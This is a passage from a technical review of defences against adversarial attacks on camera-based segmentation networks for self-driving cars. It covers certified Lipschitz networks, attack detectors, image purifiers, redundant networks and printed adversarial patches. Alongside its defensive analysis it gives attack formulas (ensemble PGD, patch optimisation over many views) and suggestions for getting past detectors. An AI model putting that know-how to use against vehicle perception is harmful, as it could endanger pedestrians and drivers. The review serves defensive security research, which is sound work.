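All the designs so far leave open how badly a better attack could damage them. A Lipschitz-constrained network gives a guarantee instead, because its layers limit how much any change to the image can alter the output. A network f has a Lipschitz constant L if, for any two images,

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

where ‖·‖ measures the length of a change. If L is 1, a change of length 0.1 in the image can change the full set of output scores by a length of at most 0.1.

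A network's Lipschitz constant limits how much a change in its input can change its output. Computing it exactly is intractable for large networks, and multiplying the constants of all the layers usually gives an estimate far too large to be useful. Massena and colleagues build the limit in from the start. They constrain the weights so that no layer can amplify a change, and rescale the results wherever the network adds or joins signals. They applied this to a convolutional network based on DeepLabV3 and left out transformers because standard attention has no such limit.

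For a correctly labelled pixel, the guarantee depends on the margin between its highest score and the second highest. The cheapest way to reverse their order is to lower the first by half the margin and raise the second by half. That change has length margin/√2, so no perturbation shorter than

R = margin / (√2 · L)

can change the pixel's label. With L = 1 and scores of 0.50 and 0.36, R is 0.10. A pixel that is already wrong has a radius of zero.

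### Counting the pixels an attacker can flip

One perturbation has to pay for all the labels it changes. Each pixel has its own output scores, so the squares of the required changes add up, and an attacker with budget ε can flip a set of pixels only if

ΣR² ≤ ε²

To find the largest possible set, the defender sorts the pixels by radius and adds up the squared radii, starting with the smallest, until adding the next one would push the total above ε².

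Suppose an image has four correctly labelled pixels with radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the budget ε is 0.4, so ε² = 0.16.

| Pixel's radius R | R² | Running total | Within 0.16? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.14 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.39 | No |

At most three pixels can flip, so the network has a certified pixel accuracy of 25%. Checking each pixel separately would give the same answer here, but not at ε = 0.35. Three pixels then have radii below the budget, but flipping all three would require a squared perturbation size of 0.14, which exceeds ε² = 0.1225. The attacker can therefore flip at most two, and the certified accuracy is 50%.

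The count is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes the attacker can make any change to the output scores within the limit, although many of those changes may not correspond to any possible image.

### Two kinds of budget

The budgets in these certificates are not the ones used in most attacks on segmentation. The usual budget limits the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single colour value:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

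Massena's certificates, like those from randomised smoothing, limit the ℓ2 norm, the length of the whole perturbation:

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σδᵢ²)

An image of 1024 × 1024 pixels has about 3.1 million colour values. If these values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, an attack that changes each of them by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 56. An ℓ2 budget of 0.1 spread evenly over the same image would change each value by about 0.014 levels on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

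An ℓ2 budget of 0.1, however, allows some changes that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 forbids. An attacker can use the whole ℓ2 budget on one colour value and change it by 25 levels, whereas the ℓ∞ budget limits each value to a change of 8. Robustness at 8/255 therefore does not imply robustness at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, and robustness at 0.1 is even weaker evidence of robustness at 8/255. Because the two budgets describe different attackers, a table that lists "0.1" beside "8/255" without naming the norms is misleading.

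### Speed and accuracy on Cityscapes

Massena and colleagues compared their network with SegCertify, the randomised-smoothing method, on 1024 × 1024 Cityscapes images. SegCertify used an ordinary DeepLabV3 trained on noisy images, and abstentions counted as errors.

| ℓ2 budget | Method | Network runs per image | Certified pixel accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 81.8% | About 0.1 s |
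| 0.1 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.5% | 59.8 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.1% | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 77.3% | About 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.9% | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.8% | 63.3 s |

The Lipschitz network is about 600 times faster than smoothing. Massena's group reports that it takes under 0.1 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. That is ten frames per second or slightly more, which is still too slow for a camera that delivers 20, but close enough for engineering to make a difference. Smoothing is too slow for that.

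With enough runs, smoothing certifies more pixels, by 7.5 points at the larger budget. Most of that lead seems to come from its more accurate underlying network. When Massena's group applied both methods to the same Lipschitz network, using small photographs of pets, smoothing needed more than 1,000 runs to give a better certificate.

The constraints lower accuracy on clean images. On Cityscapes, an unconstrained network reached 94.4% pixel accuracy and 64.6% mIoU, while a Lipschitz network with the same basic design, trained for accuracy, reached 92.1% and 51.8%. That Lipschitz network was too fragile to certify much at useful budgets, so the certified results come from networks trained to favour wider margins over accuracy. The constraints also slow training, by an amount that depends on the batch size. On the pet images, training was 2.4 times slower with batches of 30 and 9% slower with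 batches of 100.

Pixel accuracy is again a poor measure of performance on small classes. Massena and colleagues also certified the IoU for people, by considering every way an attacker could divide the budget between erasing real people from the prediction and adding false ones.

| ℓ2 budget | 0 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed IoU for people | 47.4% | 31.8% | 21.2% | 11.4% | 3.8% |

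At a budget of 0.1, the method guarantees that more than 80% of all pixels stay correct, but it guarantees almost nothing about people. They cover so few pixels that, by this pessimistic count, an attacker who concentrates on them could make the network misclassify nearly all of those pixels. Real attacks may do much less damage. On the pet images, the strongest of three attacks left accuracy above the guarantee, and the gap widened as the budget grew. But a budget of 0.1 corresponds to changing only about 650 of the image's 3.1 million colour values by one brightness level each, and the certificate does not rule out that this could remove most of the pedestrians from the segmentation.

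## Adding further models to check, clean or outvote the network

Hardening a network's weights or giving it safer layers requires retraining. A carmaker that cannot retrain its network may still add a detector that looks for signs of an attack, a model trained to repair each frame, or more segmentation networks that can outvote the original.

Some detectors rerun the deployed network or only check its output, so they don't need a second network. They still belong with the added models because the check is done outside the network.

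### Segmenting the same pixels twice

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, built a detector on the fact that a pixel's label depends on its surroundings. An attacker normally computes a perturbation for the whole frame. Cutting out part of the frame removes some of the perturbation that held the wrong labels in place, so those labels tend to change, while the labels of a clean image mostly survive. The check works as follows:

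1. Cut two random crops of 512 × 512 pixels, shifted against each other by 32 to 64 pixels in each direction. They then share 77% to 88% of their area.
2. Run the segmentation network on each crop separately.
3. Compare the two sets of labels in the shared area by computing the mIoU between them.
4. Repeat this for K pairs and average the results. Raise an alarm if the average is below the lowest value found for clean images.

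The attacks in the test turned the label map of a Cityscapes image into a picture of Hello Kitty or a plain colour. Xiao and colleagues scored the detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. With one pair of crops, the AUC was 92% to 97% against Houdini, one of the two attacks. With five or more pairs, it was 100% against both attacks.

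A simpler check compares a frame's labels with those of a blurred copy. It did about as well until the attacker took the blur into account. Its AUC then fell to 0% in several settings, meaning the attacked images looked more consistent than the clean ones.

The crops held up better. When the adaptive attacker picked K random crops and pushed both those crops and the whole frame towards the target picture, the AUC stayed near 100%. Xiao's group credit the randomness, and a full frame has 788,481 possible crop positions. But neighbouring crops share nearly all their pixels, so a perturbation that works in one probably works in the next. Drawing fresh crops at every attack step, which is the usual way to attack a random defence, would be a harder test.

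All these attacks also replaced the entire scene. An attack that erased only one pedestrian would leave far less to detect. If the network misses the pedestrian in both crops, the labels agree. If it labels the pedestrian in only one crop, Xiao and colleagues' score leaves out the pedestrian class, because it averages only over classes found in both. The only sign of the attack is then a slightly lower score for whichever class the network put in the pedestrian's place.

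The check also takes time. Each crop has an eighth of the pixels of a full frame, so five pairs of crops add as much work as 1.25 full frames. Fifty pairs, the number Xiao's group found sufficient against an informed attacker, add as much as 12.5. If time grows in proportion to pixels, ICNet would slow from 19 frames per second to about 8 with five pairs and to 1.4 with 50.

### Comparing edges in the image, the labels and the distances

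Where a parked car ends and the road begins, the image usually has a visible edge, the label changes and the distance changes sharply. An attack can move the edges in the network's outputs while barely changing those in the image. Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, use this mismatch to detect attacks. Their detector extracts edges from the image and from a multi-task network's two outputs, labels and distances, then measures the structural similarity of each pair of edge maps. It raises an alarm if at least two of the three similarities fall below their thresholds.

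Klingner and colleagues added a training loss that rewards matching edges, which makes later mismatches easier to detect. This raised the detection rate for FGSM on Cityscapes, averaged over six perturbation strengths, from 70% to 75%. A version that compares only the image and the labels, without distance estimates, reached 67%.

The table shows the percentage of attacked images that the detector caught at different values of ε. The thresholds were set so that 5% of clean images would raise a false alarm. O-PGD, an attack designed to get past detectors, had fooled most of the leading ones for image classification.

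| Images and perturbation | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, random Gaussian noise | 11 | 49 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Cityscapes, FGSM | 9 | 43 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cityscapes, PGD | 10 | 37 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| Cityscapes, O-PGD | 11 | 37 | 89 | 100 | 100 |
| KITTI, PGD | 6 | 5 | 31 | 71 | 96 |
| KITTI, O-PGD | 6 | 9 | 26 | 62 | 99 |

A detector that flagged frames at random would catch 5%, so at ε = 1 this one is close to useless. The segmentation attack TsallisPGD cut an undefended PSPNet's pixel accuracy to 7.2% with perturbations of at most a quarter of a brightness level. The detector therefore catches strong perturbations but misses weak ones that can already ruin the output. Klingner's group acknowledge this and suggest using robust training against perturbations up to somewhere between 4 and 8, and the detector against stronger ones. That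 would work well if robust training were good enough, but so far the street networks that keep some accuracy in that range under strong attacks have lost about half of their clean mIoU.

Klingner and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and maximises

J = J_depth + J_seg − μ · J_con

where J_depth and J_seg are the losses for distances and labels, J_con measures how badly the edges disagree, and μ sets how much the attacker cares about hiding. At ε = 4 on Cityscapes, the detector caught 84% of PGD attacks without the last term, 85% with μ = 0.01 and 83% with μ = 1. Klingner's explanation is that wrecking the outputs and keeping their edges in place are conflicting goals, and they conclude that knowing the detector does not let an attacker fool it.

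That conclusion seems too strong. The rates could also have hardly moved at either value of μ because the extra term was too weak to steer the attack. A more convincing test would raise μ until the alarms stopped, then measure how much damage the attack still did. The attacker in these tests also tried to ruin both outputs completely. Removing a single pedestrian from the labels and the distances would displace only a few edges, and the detector averages over the whole image. Klingner and colleagues concede that it may miss local perturbations and propose checking parts of the image separately.

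Speed is less of a problem than with the crops. The network and detector together ran at 20 frames per second on a Tesla P100, and the detector took a negligible share of the time.

### Measuring how unsure the network is

Maag and Fischer (2024), in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, need only the class probabilities from the network's normal run. One measure of uncertainty is the entropy of a pixel's probabilities:

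H = −Σ p_k log p_k

A pixel with 99% for one class and 1% for another has an entropy of 0.06, and a pixel split evenly between two classes has 0.69. Maag and Fischer average the entropy and two similar measures over the image, and add the average probability of each class. For Cityscapes this describes a frame by 22 numbers. They tried four simple detectors on these numbers:

- a threshold on the average entropy alone;
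- two outlier detectors that learn what clean images look like and flag anything unusual;
- a logistic regression trained on clean images and on images from one weak targeted attack, and then tested on other attacks.

The regression did best overall. Targeted gradient attacks were easier to detect than untargeted ones, and every detector was more than 80% accurate on them. Long untargeted attacks were harder to detect because the network often labelled large areas wrongly but confidently, which left little uncertainty to measure.

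The most relevant result for driving is on the attack that erases pedestrians, where the regression told attacked images from clean ones with up to 96.9% accuracy, even though the attack leaves most labels alone. However, Maag and Fischer ran this attack with a budget of 25.5 brightness levels, about two and a half times the 10 that sufficed on ICNet. They also reported accuracy at the best of 40 thresholds, chosen using the attacked images, whereas a carmaker has to set the threshold before knowing the attack.

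The attack's settings may also have helped the detector. The attack stops pushing a pixel at 75% confidence, where its entropy is 0.56 if the remaining 25% is on one other class. That is ten times the entropy of a pixel at 99%. An attacker could keep pushing to lower the entropy. Maag and Fischer assume that the attacker knows the segmentation network but not the detector, so they did not test an attack that aims for confident wrong labels. Such an attack would be easy to write because entropy has a usable gradient.

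Nobody has compared the three detectors directly. Maag and Fischer rejected the crop check as a baseline because it needs several runs of the network. The closest comparison is by Klingner and colleagues, who adapted an older output-based detector for segmentation. Averaged over the six attack strengths, it caught 62% of FGSM attacks on Cityscapes, while the edge check caught 75%.

### A false alarm every five seconds

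At 20 frames per second, a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm every five seconds on average, and the 5% rate that Klingner's group used means one every second.

Attacks are rare, so nearly all of these alarms would be false. Suppose an attacker alters one second of video in 100 hours of driving. At 20 frames per second, the vehicle processes 7.2 million frames in that time, and a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate flags about 72,000 clean ones. Even if the detector also catches all 20 attacked frames, only about 1 in 3,600 alarms is real.

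Reducing false alarms to one per hour would require a rate of 1 in 72,000 frames. The 500 images in the Cityscapes validation set are far too few to measure that. A detector with no false alarms on all 500 could still have a true rate of 0.6%, or one alarm every eight seconds. A stricter threshold also misses more attacks. On KITTI at ε = 4, Klingner's detector caught about 90% of FGSM attacks when allowed a 20% false-alarm rate, but 42% when allowed 5%. At ε = 16, it caught every attack without any false alarms.

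Waiting for several alarms in a row would probably prevent fewer false alarms than it would if frames were independent. Successive frames show almost the same scene, so whatever triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next. Shadows and road texture, for example, produce edges in the image that match no edge in the labels or distances, and a tree-lined street has shadows for as long as the car drives along it. If frames were independent, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce three in a row about once in a million frames, or every 14 hours. With similar successive frames, the average rate per frame would be the same, but the alarms would come in long runs. Waiting for three alarms also adds a delay of 0.15 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about two metres. Only a test on continuous driving video can show how much waiting helps.

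### What the vehicle can do after an alarm

Klingner and colleagues say that the detector can warn the planning system so that it can take suitable measures, but they don't specify which. The choice depends on the vehicle's other sensors. The research vehicle that Bär and colleagues describe also carries radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Both can find obstacles without the camera. The vehicle detects lane markings and traffic signs mainly with the camera, so if it stops relying on the camera, it can probably still avoid a collision but can't drive on as usual. It would be sensible to slow down, keep a larger distance, and pull over if the alarm persists. The vehicle shouldn't brake hard at the first alarm, because false alarms occur every few seconds and there may be cars behind.

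An attacker may want to trigger the detector. In the table above, random noise at ε = 4 set it off in 99% of Cityscapes frames. If a persistent alarm makes a car stop, someone with access to its camera stream could stop it without knowing anything about its networks.

The detector could also send only the frames it flags to a cleaning model. Most unattacked frames would then keep the detail that cleaning removes, and the cleaning model could spend longer on each frame than one that has to process them all.

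### Cleaning frames with an autoencoder

An autoencoder compresses an image into a smaller set of signals and rebuilds the image from them. If a defender trains it to rebuild clean originals from distorted images, it learns to leave out the distortion. *DriveGuard* (Papachristodoulou, Kyrkou and Theocharides, 2021) describes an autoencoder for driving with four encoding and four decoding layers, and shortcuts that carry fine detail past the compressed stage. Its most elaborate version also uses the previous frame to fill gaps in the current one.

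The distortions used to train the cleaner were several kinds of random noise, stacked lines and blanked-out areas. At the highest level, random dark and bright dots replaced 40% of the pixels. One in four training images was left undistorted, because the cleaner runs on every frame and must not degrade undistorted ones. The loss combined mean squared pixel error with structural similarity.

The table shows how well an unchanged DeepLabv3 segmented simulated streets after cleaning, averaged over five noise levels, including none.

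| Cleaner | Pixel accuracy | IoU score |
|---|---|---|
| Median filter | 52.8% | 24.8% |
| Bilateral filter | 54.5% | 19.9% |
| Plain autoencoder | 52.9% | 20.2% |
| With shortcuts and the combined loss | 61.5% | 26.3% |
| With the previous frame as well | 67.9% | 30.2% |

The plain autoencoder was no better than two classical filters. The version that also used the previous frame was clearly better, and it was the only cleaner that could restore blanked-out areas. With it, the network's pixel accuracy on clean frames was 74.9%, the same as without a cleaner. A cleaner that restores the image well does not necessarily restore the labels. The bilateral filter's average squared error was 12 times that of the median filter, yet the network labelled slightly more pixels correctly after bilateral filtering.

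Papachristodoulou and colleagues acknowledge that their distortions lower image quality in general and aren't aimed at any label, so the results are not evidence about adversarial perturbations. An attacker with the cleaner's weights can treat the cleaner and segmentation network as one longer network and compute the gradient through both, since every layer of the autoencoder is differentiable. Using the previous frame helps little against someone who tampers with the camera cable, because that frame will be perturbed too. Papachristodoulou and colleagues call the design lightweight but give no running time.

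### Diffusion purification

Newer cleaners use diffusion models, which remove noise step by step. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) describes the original procedure, DiffPure. The defender adds a small amount of random noise to the image, meant to mask the perturbation, and the model then removes both together. The model has learned what clean images look like, so the method needs no examples of attacks.

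The main difficulty is choosing the noise level. Too little noise leaves the perturbation intact, but *Divide and Conquer* (2025) points out that too much destroys image content, so the network fails even on clean images. It therefore varies the noise across the image according to where the classifier's attention falls. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, argue instead that earlier purifiers used too little noise, and that adding more throughout the process makes purifiers more robust.

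Both are about classifying whole images. A classifier can tolerate a lot of repainting as long as the main object stays recognisable. In a road scene, strong noise could erase a distant pedestrian a few pixels wide, and the model might then fill the gap with plausible empty pavement. *Divide and Conquer* is therefore probably the better guide for segmentation, although this needs testing.

Few experiments have tested purification on segmentation. *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models* (2023) cleaned aerial and satellite images. It used one diffusion model per dataset against seven kinds of attack and outperformed earlier purifiers. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* put a diffusion model in front of a segmentation network on Cityscapes to remove the noise that randomised smoothing deliberately adds to obtain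 certificates. This does not test whether purification restores the labels of an attacked street scene.

Running times have fallen quickly. Nguyen and colleagues report 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image, 47 times faster than the previous best method. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, compressed the many denoising steps into a faster model and report about 0.2 seconds. A camera running at 20 frames per second allows 0.05 seconds per frame. Street frames are also much larger: a full Cityscapes frame has about 42 times as many pixels as the 224 × 224 images that classifiers commonly use. If running time grew in proportion to the number of pixels, Nguyen's method would take about 45 seconds per frame. Shrinking the image first would save time but lose detail in small objects.

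In-car hardware makes this harder. *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* (2025) argues that a purifier built on a generative network is impractical for real-time use on the Nvidia Orin, a computer for vehicles. The paper's own purifier has over 99% fewer parameters, and the team ran it on a demonstration vehicle with data from a 20-minute city drive. However, it cleans lidar scans, and nobody has shown that such a small model could clean camera images. The drive data had no hand-made labels, so the test measured whether the purifier restored the network's usual predictions, not whether they were correct.

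### Three networks and a vote

Extra segmentation networks can help because if an attack fools one network, the others may still be right. In *On the Robustness of Redundant Teacher-Student Frameworks for Semantic Segmentation*, Bär, Hüger and colleagues (2019) combined a fixed teacher network, a fixed student network and a second student that keeps adapting while the vehicle drives. A student ordinarily learns to imitate its teacher, including the teacher's internal signals, so it would probably share the teacher's weaknesses. The group therefore used an inverse feature matching loss, which pushes the internal signals apart while the student still learns to segment properly. With perturbations computed on the fixed student, they raised the share of clean mIoU retained on Cityscapes from about 35% to about 80%.

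A year later, *Robust Semantic Segmentation by Redundant Networks With a Layer-Specific Loss Contribution* (Bär, Klingner and colleagues, 2020) refined this loss and added a majority vote. If two networks label a pixel "pedestrian" and one labels it "road", the system labels it "pedestrian". Under the strongest attacks in their tests, the system raised mIoU from 1–2% to about 50%, and on clean images mIoU stayed at about 75.7%. The system nearly always did as well as the best network that the attacker had not targeted.

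This defence depends on keeping one network out of the attacker's reach. The 2019 work states that it protects against perturbations created from knowledge of the static models. The adapting student is hard to attack because its current weights differ from those in any copy the attacker obtained earlier. An intruder who can read the vehicle's memory, or imitate the adaptation on the same video, would have a good idea of the current weights. Constant change is also awkward for the carmaker, because the network on the road is no longer the one that passed the safety tests.

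Running three networks of ICNet's size one after another would also cut the speed to about 6 frames per second on the P100, not counting the time needed to adapt the student.

### Picking the most confident network

Mo, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Trained Dynamic Ensemble*, keep a pool of adversarially trained networks and use the most confident one for each frame. They call this a moving target defence because the attacker can't be sure which network will process a given frame. They report significantly better robustness against both pixel-level perturbations and adversarial patches, and high performance on clean images.

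Choosing a network by its confidence is risky. Bär's 2019 work motivates its defence by noting that attacked networks misclassify with high confidence, and Maag and Fischer saw the same over large areas of their attacked street scenes. An attacker could fool one network in the pool and raise its confidence above the others' so that it is selected. A majority vote among three networks is safer in this respect, because it fails only if two of them are wrong about the same pixel. The choice is also easier to predict than the name suggests, because an attacker who has the whole pool can work out which network will be selected if the choice depends only on the frame.

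### One perturbation for all of them

Xiao and colleagues trained three networks of the same design from different random starting weights and attacked each one until at least 96% of its pixels had the attacker's chosen label. Each perturbation had hardly any of the intended effect on the other two networks, which seems to favour using redundant networks.

This shows that a perturbation made for one network rarely controls another. An attacker who has all the networks can do better by adding up their losses and following the combined gradient:

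xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign( Σₘ ∇ₓ Jₘ(xᵗ, y) ) )

Here Jₘ is the loss of network m, and the rest is ordinary PGD. Suppose three networks have unrelated gradients of equal strength. For each colour value, the attack follows the sign that at least two of the gradients share. Any one network's gradient has that sign 75% of the time, because it differs only when both others have the opposite sign. A quarter of the changes therefore lower that network's loss and cancel the effect of another quarter, so its loss rises about half as fast as under an attack on it alone.

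By this estimate, fooling all three networks takes a perturbation about twice as large as fooling one. That adds little protection, because a change of less than one brightness level can ruin an undefended network and attackers are commonly allowed 8. Networks trained on the same streets probably also have related gradients, which makes the attack easier still. The estimate treats the networks as linear, but it fits Arnab and colleagues' finding that a single perturbation broke all three branches of their multi-scale network.

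The same argument applies to detectors, because a detector's result is one more output for the attacker to control. Halmosi and colleagues therefore consider both Klingner's detector and Bär's redundant networks useful in practice but not hard defences.

Halmosi's group add that the detector's inventors, Klingner and colleagues, agree, but the inventors concede less. They attacked both tasks and the detector at once and found no drop in detection. Citing Mao's analysis of multi-task networks, they argue that each additional goal makes the attacker's problem harder. But that analysis implies that the attack will be weaker, not that it will be impossible, and Halmosi's group did not attack the detector themselves. For Bär's system, the answer is that the attacker cannot include a network in the sum without knowing its current weights. This is a reasonable reply if the attacker stole the weights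 before the drive, and a fair test would let the attacker train a copy of the adapting student on similar video and include that copy in the sum. Bär and colleagues note in their 2021 article that an attack by Carlini and Wagner had proved extremely effective against detectors of adversarial images.

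## Defending against printed patches on the road

Nearly every defence described so far assumes an attacker who can alter the digital camera image. An attacker using an adversarial patch only needs to print it and hang it where cars will pass. No perturbation budget applies inside the patch, so the attacker can use any printable colour there, but cannot change anything outside it. Anyone on the street can see the patch, although a garish poster may not stand out among advertisements.

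An attacker who uses a printed poster can't control exactly what reaches the network, as they could with a digital perturbation. The poster covers few pixels from far away and many close up, the camera captures it at an angle, its brightness changes with the weather, and printing shifts its colours.

### Optimising a patch over many views

The standard answer is expectation over transformation (EOT), a method that Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues published in 2018. The attacker looks for the patch δ that does the most damage on average over many street images x and many random changes t to the patch's size, position, brightness and noise:

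δ* = argmax_δ E₍ₓ,ₜ₎ [ L(f(x ⊕ t(δ)), y) ]

Here ⊕ means pasting the changed patch into the image, f is the network, y the correct labels and L the loss. Like PGD, the search follows the gradient, but it adjusts only the patch's colours and sums the gradient over many images. Extra terms in the loss favour smooth patterns and printable colours.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) adapted this method to segmentation. Its loss ignores the pixels under the patch and, much as SegPGD does, gives more weight to the other pixels that the network still classifies correctly while there are many of them. Against ICNet, the attack with this loss levelled off after about 25 passes through the images, while the attack with plain cross-entropy was still slowly improving after 200.

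### From street photographs to a real poster

Nesti and colleagues optimised patches on 250 Cityscapes training images and tested them on the 500 validation images. The table shows mIoU (%) with a random patch, an EOT patch, and a patch optimised for one fixed position and no other changes. The random patch is the right baseline because any poster hides part of the scene.

| Network | 150 × 300 pixels | 200 × 400 pixels | 300 × 600 pixels |
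|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 70 / 58 / 54 | 67 / 50 / 45 | 60 / 38 / 28 |
| BiSeNet | 63 / 45 / 39 | 61 / 29 / 21 | 54 / 19 / 5 |
| DDRNet | 73 / 65 / 55 | 71 / 59 / 42 | 65 / 45 / 9 |
| PSPNet | 76 / 42 / 33 | 73 / 23 / 0 | 67 / 1 / 0 |

The largest patch covers 8.6% of the frame and almost completely destroys PSPNet's output. PSPNet summarises the whole image and feeds that summary to every position, which probably lets the patch affect distant pixels. The other three networks are designed for speed and keep more of their score.

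The fixed-position patches did the most damage on photographs but almost none in CARLA, a driving simulator. Nesti and colleagues put patches on 3.75 × 7.5 metre billboards at three places in the simulator. The fixed-position patches lowered mIoU by at most 2 points compared with a random patch, EOT patches by 1 to 10, and patches optimised with the exact positions of the camera and the billboard by 2 to 13. Pasting a patch into the same spot of every photograph is therefore a poor test of how much damage a poster would do.

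Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, added attacks with two patches. On Cityscapes, the largest single patch cut ICNet's mIoU from 75% to 43%, while two patches with the same total area cut it from 68% to 21%. These scores leave out the pixels under the patches. Two patches also did more damage than one to DDRNet, but to BiSeNet only at the largest size. In CARLA, two full-size billboards lowered the networks' scores by between 2 and 16 points.

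They also tried to hide pedestrians from the networks. Two patches optimised for a single image cut the IoU for pedestrians from 65% to 26% on DDRNet, and by similar amounts on ICNet and BiSeNet. When the same patches had to work on every image, the IoU fell only from 89% to 88% on DDRNet, from 76% to 73% on ICNet and from 85% to 70% on BiSeNet. A fixed poster thus seems far worse at hiding pedestrians than the universal perturbation of Metzen and colleagues, which can change every pixel. Getting road labelled as pavement was easier. One pair of patches cut DDRNet's IoU for road from 98% to 12% over the whole validation set.

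Both studies report a physical test against ICNet. The researchers took 1,000 dashboard photographs of their own city, optimised a patch on them and printed it as a 1 × 2 metre poster. As the car approached, the poster disrupted the segmentation of a growing area around it, but distant parts of the scene kept their labels. In the earlier frames, fewer than 15% of the pixels outside the poster were labelled differently than in copies of those frames with the poster painted white.

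It seems premature to question the practical relevance of such attacks based on these results, as Nesti's group did. The group tested only one poster, a fourteenth the area of the simulated billboards, at one location, and could not do outdoor tests of the stronger method, which uses exact positions. Local damage can also be serious if the patch is in the right place. *Adversarial Manhole* (2024), for example, describes patches in the lane that look like manhole covers and, in simulated driving, mislead segmentation and distance estimation, both of which are among the three sources that Klingner's edge detector compares.

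There is also some evidence that a patch optimised on simulated images can work when printed, without further optimisation. In *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022), such a patch made a network label a real cylinder as a cube. The scenes contained only simple shapes, so they were much simpler than a street.

### Patches made for another network

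An attacker who doesn't know which network a car uses needs a patch that transfers, meaning it also works on networks it wasn't made for. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) made one 200 × 200 pixel patch for each of seven networks and tried every patch on every network. Six of the networks were convolutional (ICNet, two versions of BiSeNet and three sizes of PIDNet), and the seventh, SegFormer, was a transformer.

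Each patch lowered the mIoU of the network it was made for, but did not lower any other network's mIoU by more than 0.25 points, even within the PIDNet family. SegFormer's mIoU fell from 81% to 45% under its own patch, and BiSeNetV2's fell from 68% to 30% under its own. The other five networks lost between 4 and 13 points to theirs.

This is less reassuring than it looks, because Shekhar and colleagues did not optimise their patches to transfer. They also pasted each patch into the centre of the frame at a constant size and varied only the street image behind it, so they did not test what happens with a real poster as a car approaches.

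Other attacks transfer better. *SwitchPatch* (2025), which describes patches whose effect the attacker can switch, reports success rates of 47% to 60% for patches transferred between the transformers SegFormer and SETR, and 19% to 39% between either of them and the convolutional DeepLabV3. The patch in *OmniPatch* works against both kinds of network because it was optimised using one of each. Using an unusual or secret network therefore protects a carmaker mainly against attackers who haven't designed their patches to work across different networks.

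### How far the damage spreads

In Shekhar's examples, patches made for convolutional networks mostly changed nearby labels, whereas the patch made for SegFormer caused it to label sky and trees far from the patch as buildings. Shekhar's group attribute this to the transformer's attention mechanism.

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues found the same difference in a comparison of 14 Cityscapes networks. They perturbed only a square at the centre of the image, by up to 16/255 or 32/255, and scored the pixels outside it. With a square of 100 × 100 pixels and the 16/255 limit, a SegFormer's accuracy outside the square fell from 73% to 25%. DeepLabV3 with a ResNet encoder was much more robust. The 25% combines three attacks, so any single perturbation may do less damage. With a larger square of 200 × 200 pixels, the SegFormers lost about 60% of their accuracy to a single attack. Moving the square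 to a corner hardly reduced the loss.

Choosing a convolutional network with a limited field of view is thus a defence against patches, in the class of network changes. But SegFormer clearly performed better when the researchers covered half the image with random noise instead, which matters because cars encounter dirt and glare more often than adversarial posters. Averaging the outputs of a SegFormer and a convolutional network kept most of the resistance to attack and recovered some of the resistance to noise, even though the attacks targeted the combined system. However, this requires running a second network on every frame.

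### Looking for over-activated signals

A small patch that changes labels well outside its own area has to produce unusually strong signals inside the network. Rossolini and colleagues built a detector on this idea, by simplifying an earlier method called HyperNeuron:

1. Read the signals at the first layer where the network's parallel branches join. A patch that avoids suspicion in one branch still has to pass through this layer.
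2. At each position, keep only the strongest signal.
3. Subtract the average for clean images and divide by the standard deviation, both computed beforehand from 1,000 street images.
4. Add up the values that exceed the 99.9th percentile for clean images, and raise an alarm if the sum is above a threshold.

This added model only detects patches. It needs no second network and adds little to the running time, while HyperNeuron adds 20% on ICNet and 50% on BiSeNet. For BiSeNet, a single threshold separated all clean Cityscapes validation images from all patched ones at all three patch sizes.

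The group then attacked the detector, giving a weight β to damaging the labels and 1 − β to keeping the signals normal. They tried eleven values of β from 0 to 1. The alarms stopped at some weights, unlike in the test of Klingner's detector, but patches that hid well did hardly more damage to ICNet than random ones. With one fixed threshold, the detector caught the patches with β of 0.8 or more and flagged no clean images.

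Rossolini's group conclude that a patch cannot do much damage without over-activating the network. That may be right, but their attack penalised every deviation from the clean average, although the detector counts only the extreme ones. An attacker who penalised only those might find patches that do more damage without triggering the detector.

The detector was less reliable on the real poster. Printing and filming weakened the signals, so the group lowered the threshold until the detector flagged 1% of clean calibration images. It then caught the poster in the closest frames but missed it in an earlier frame where several areas already had wrong labels.

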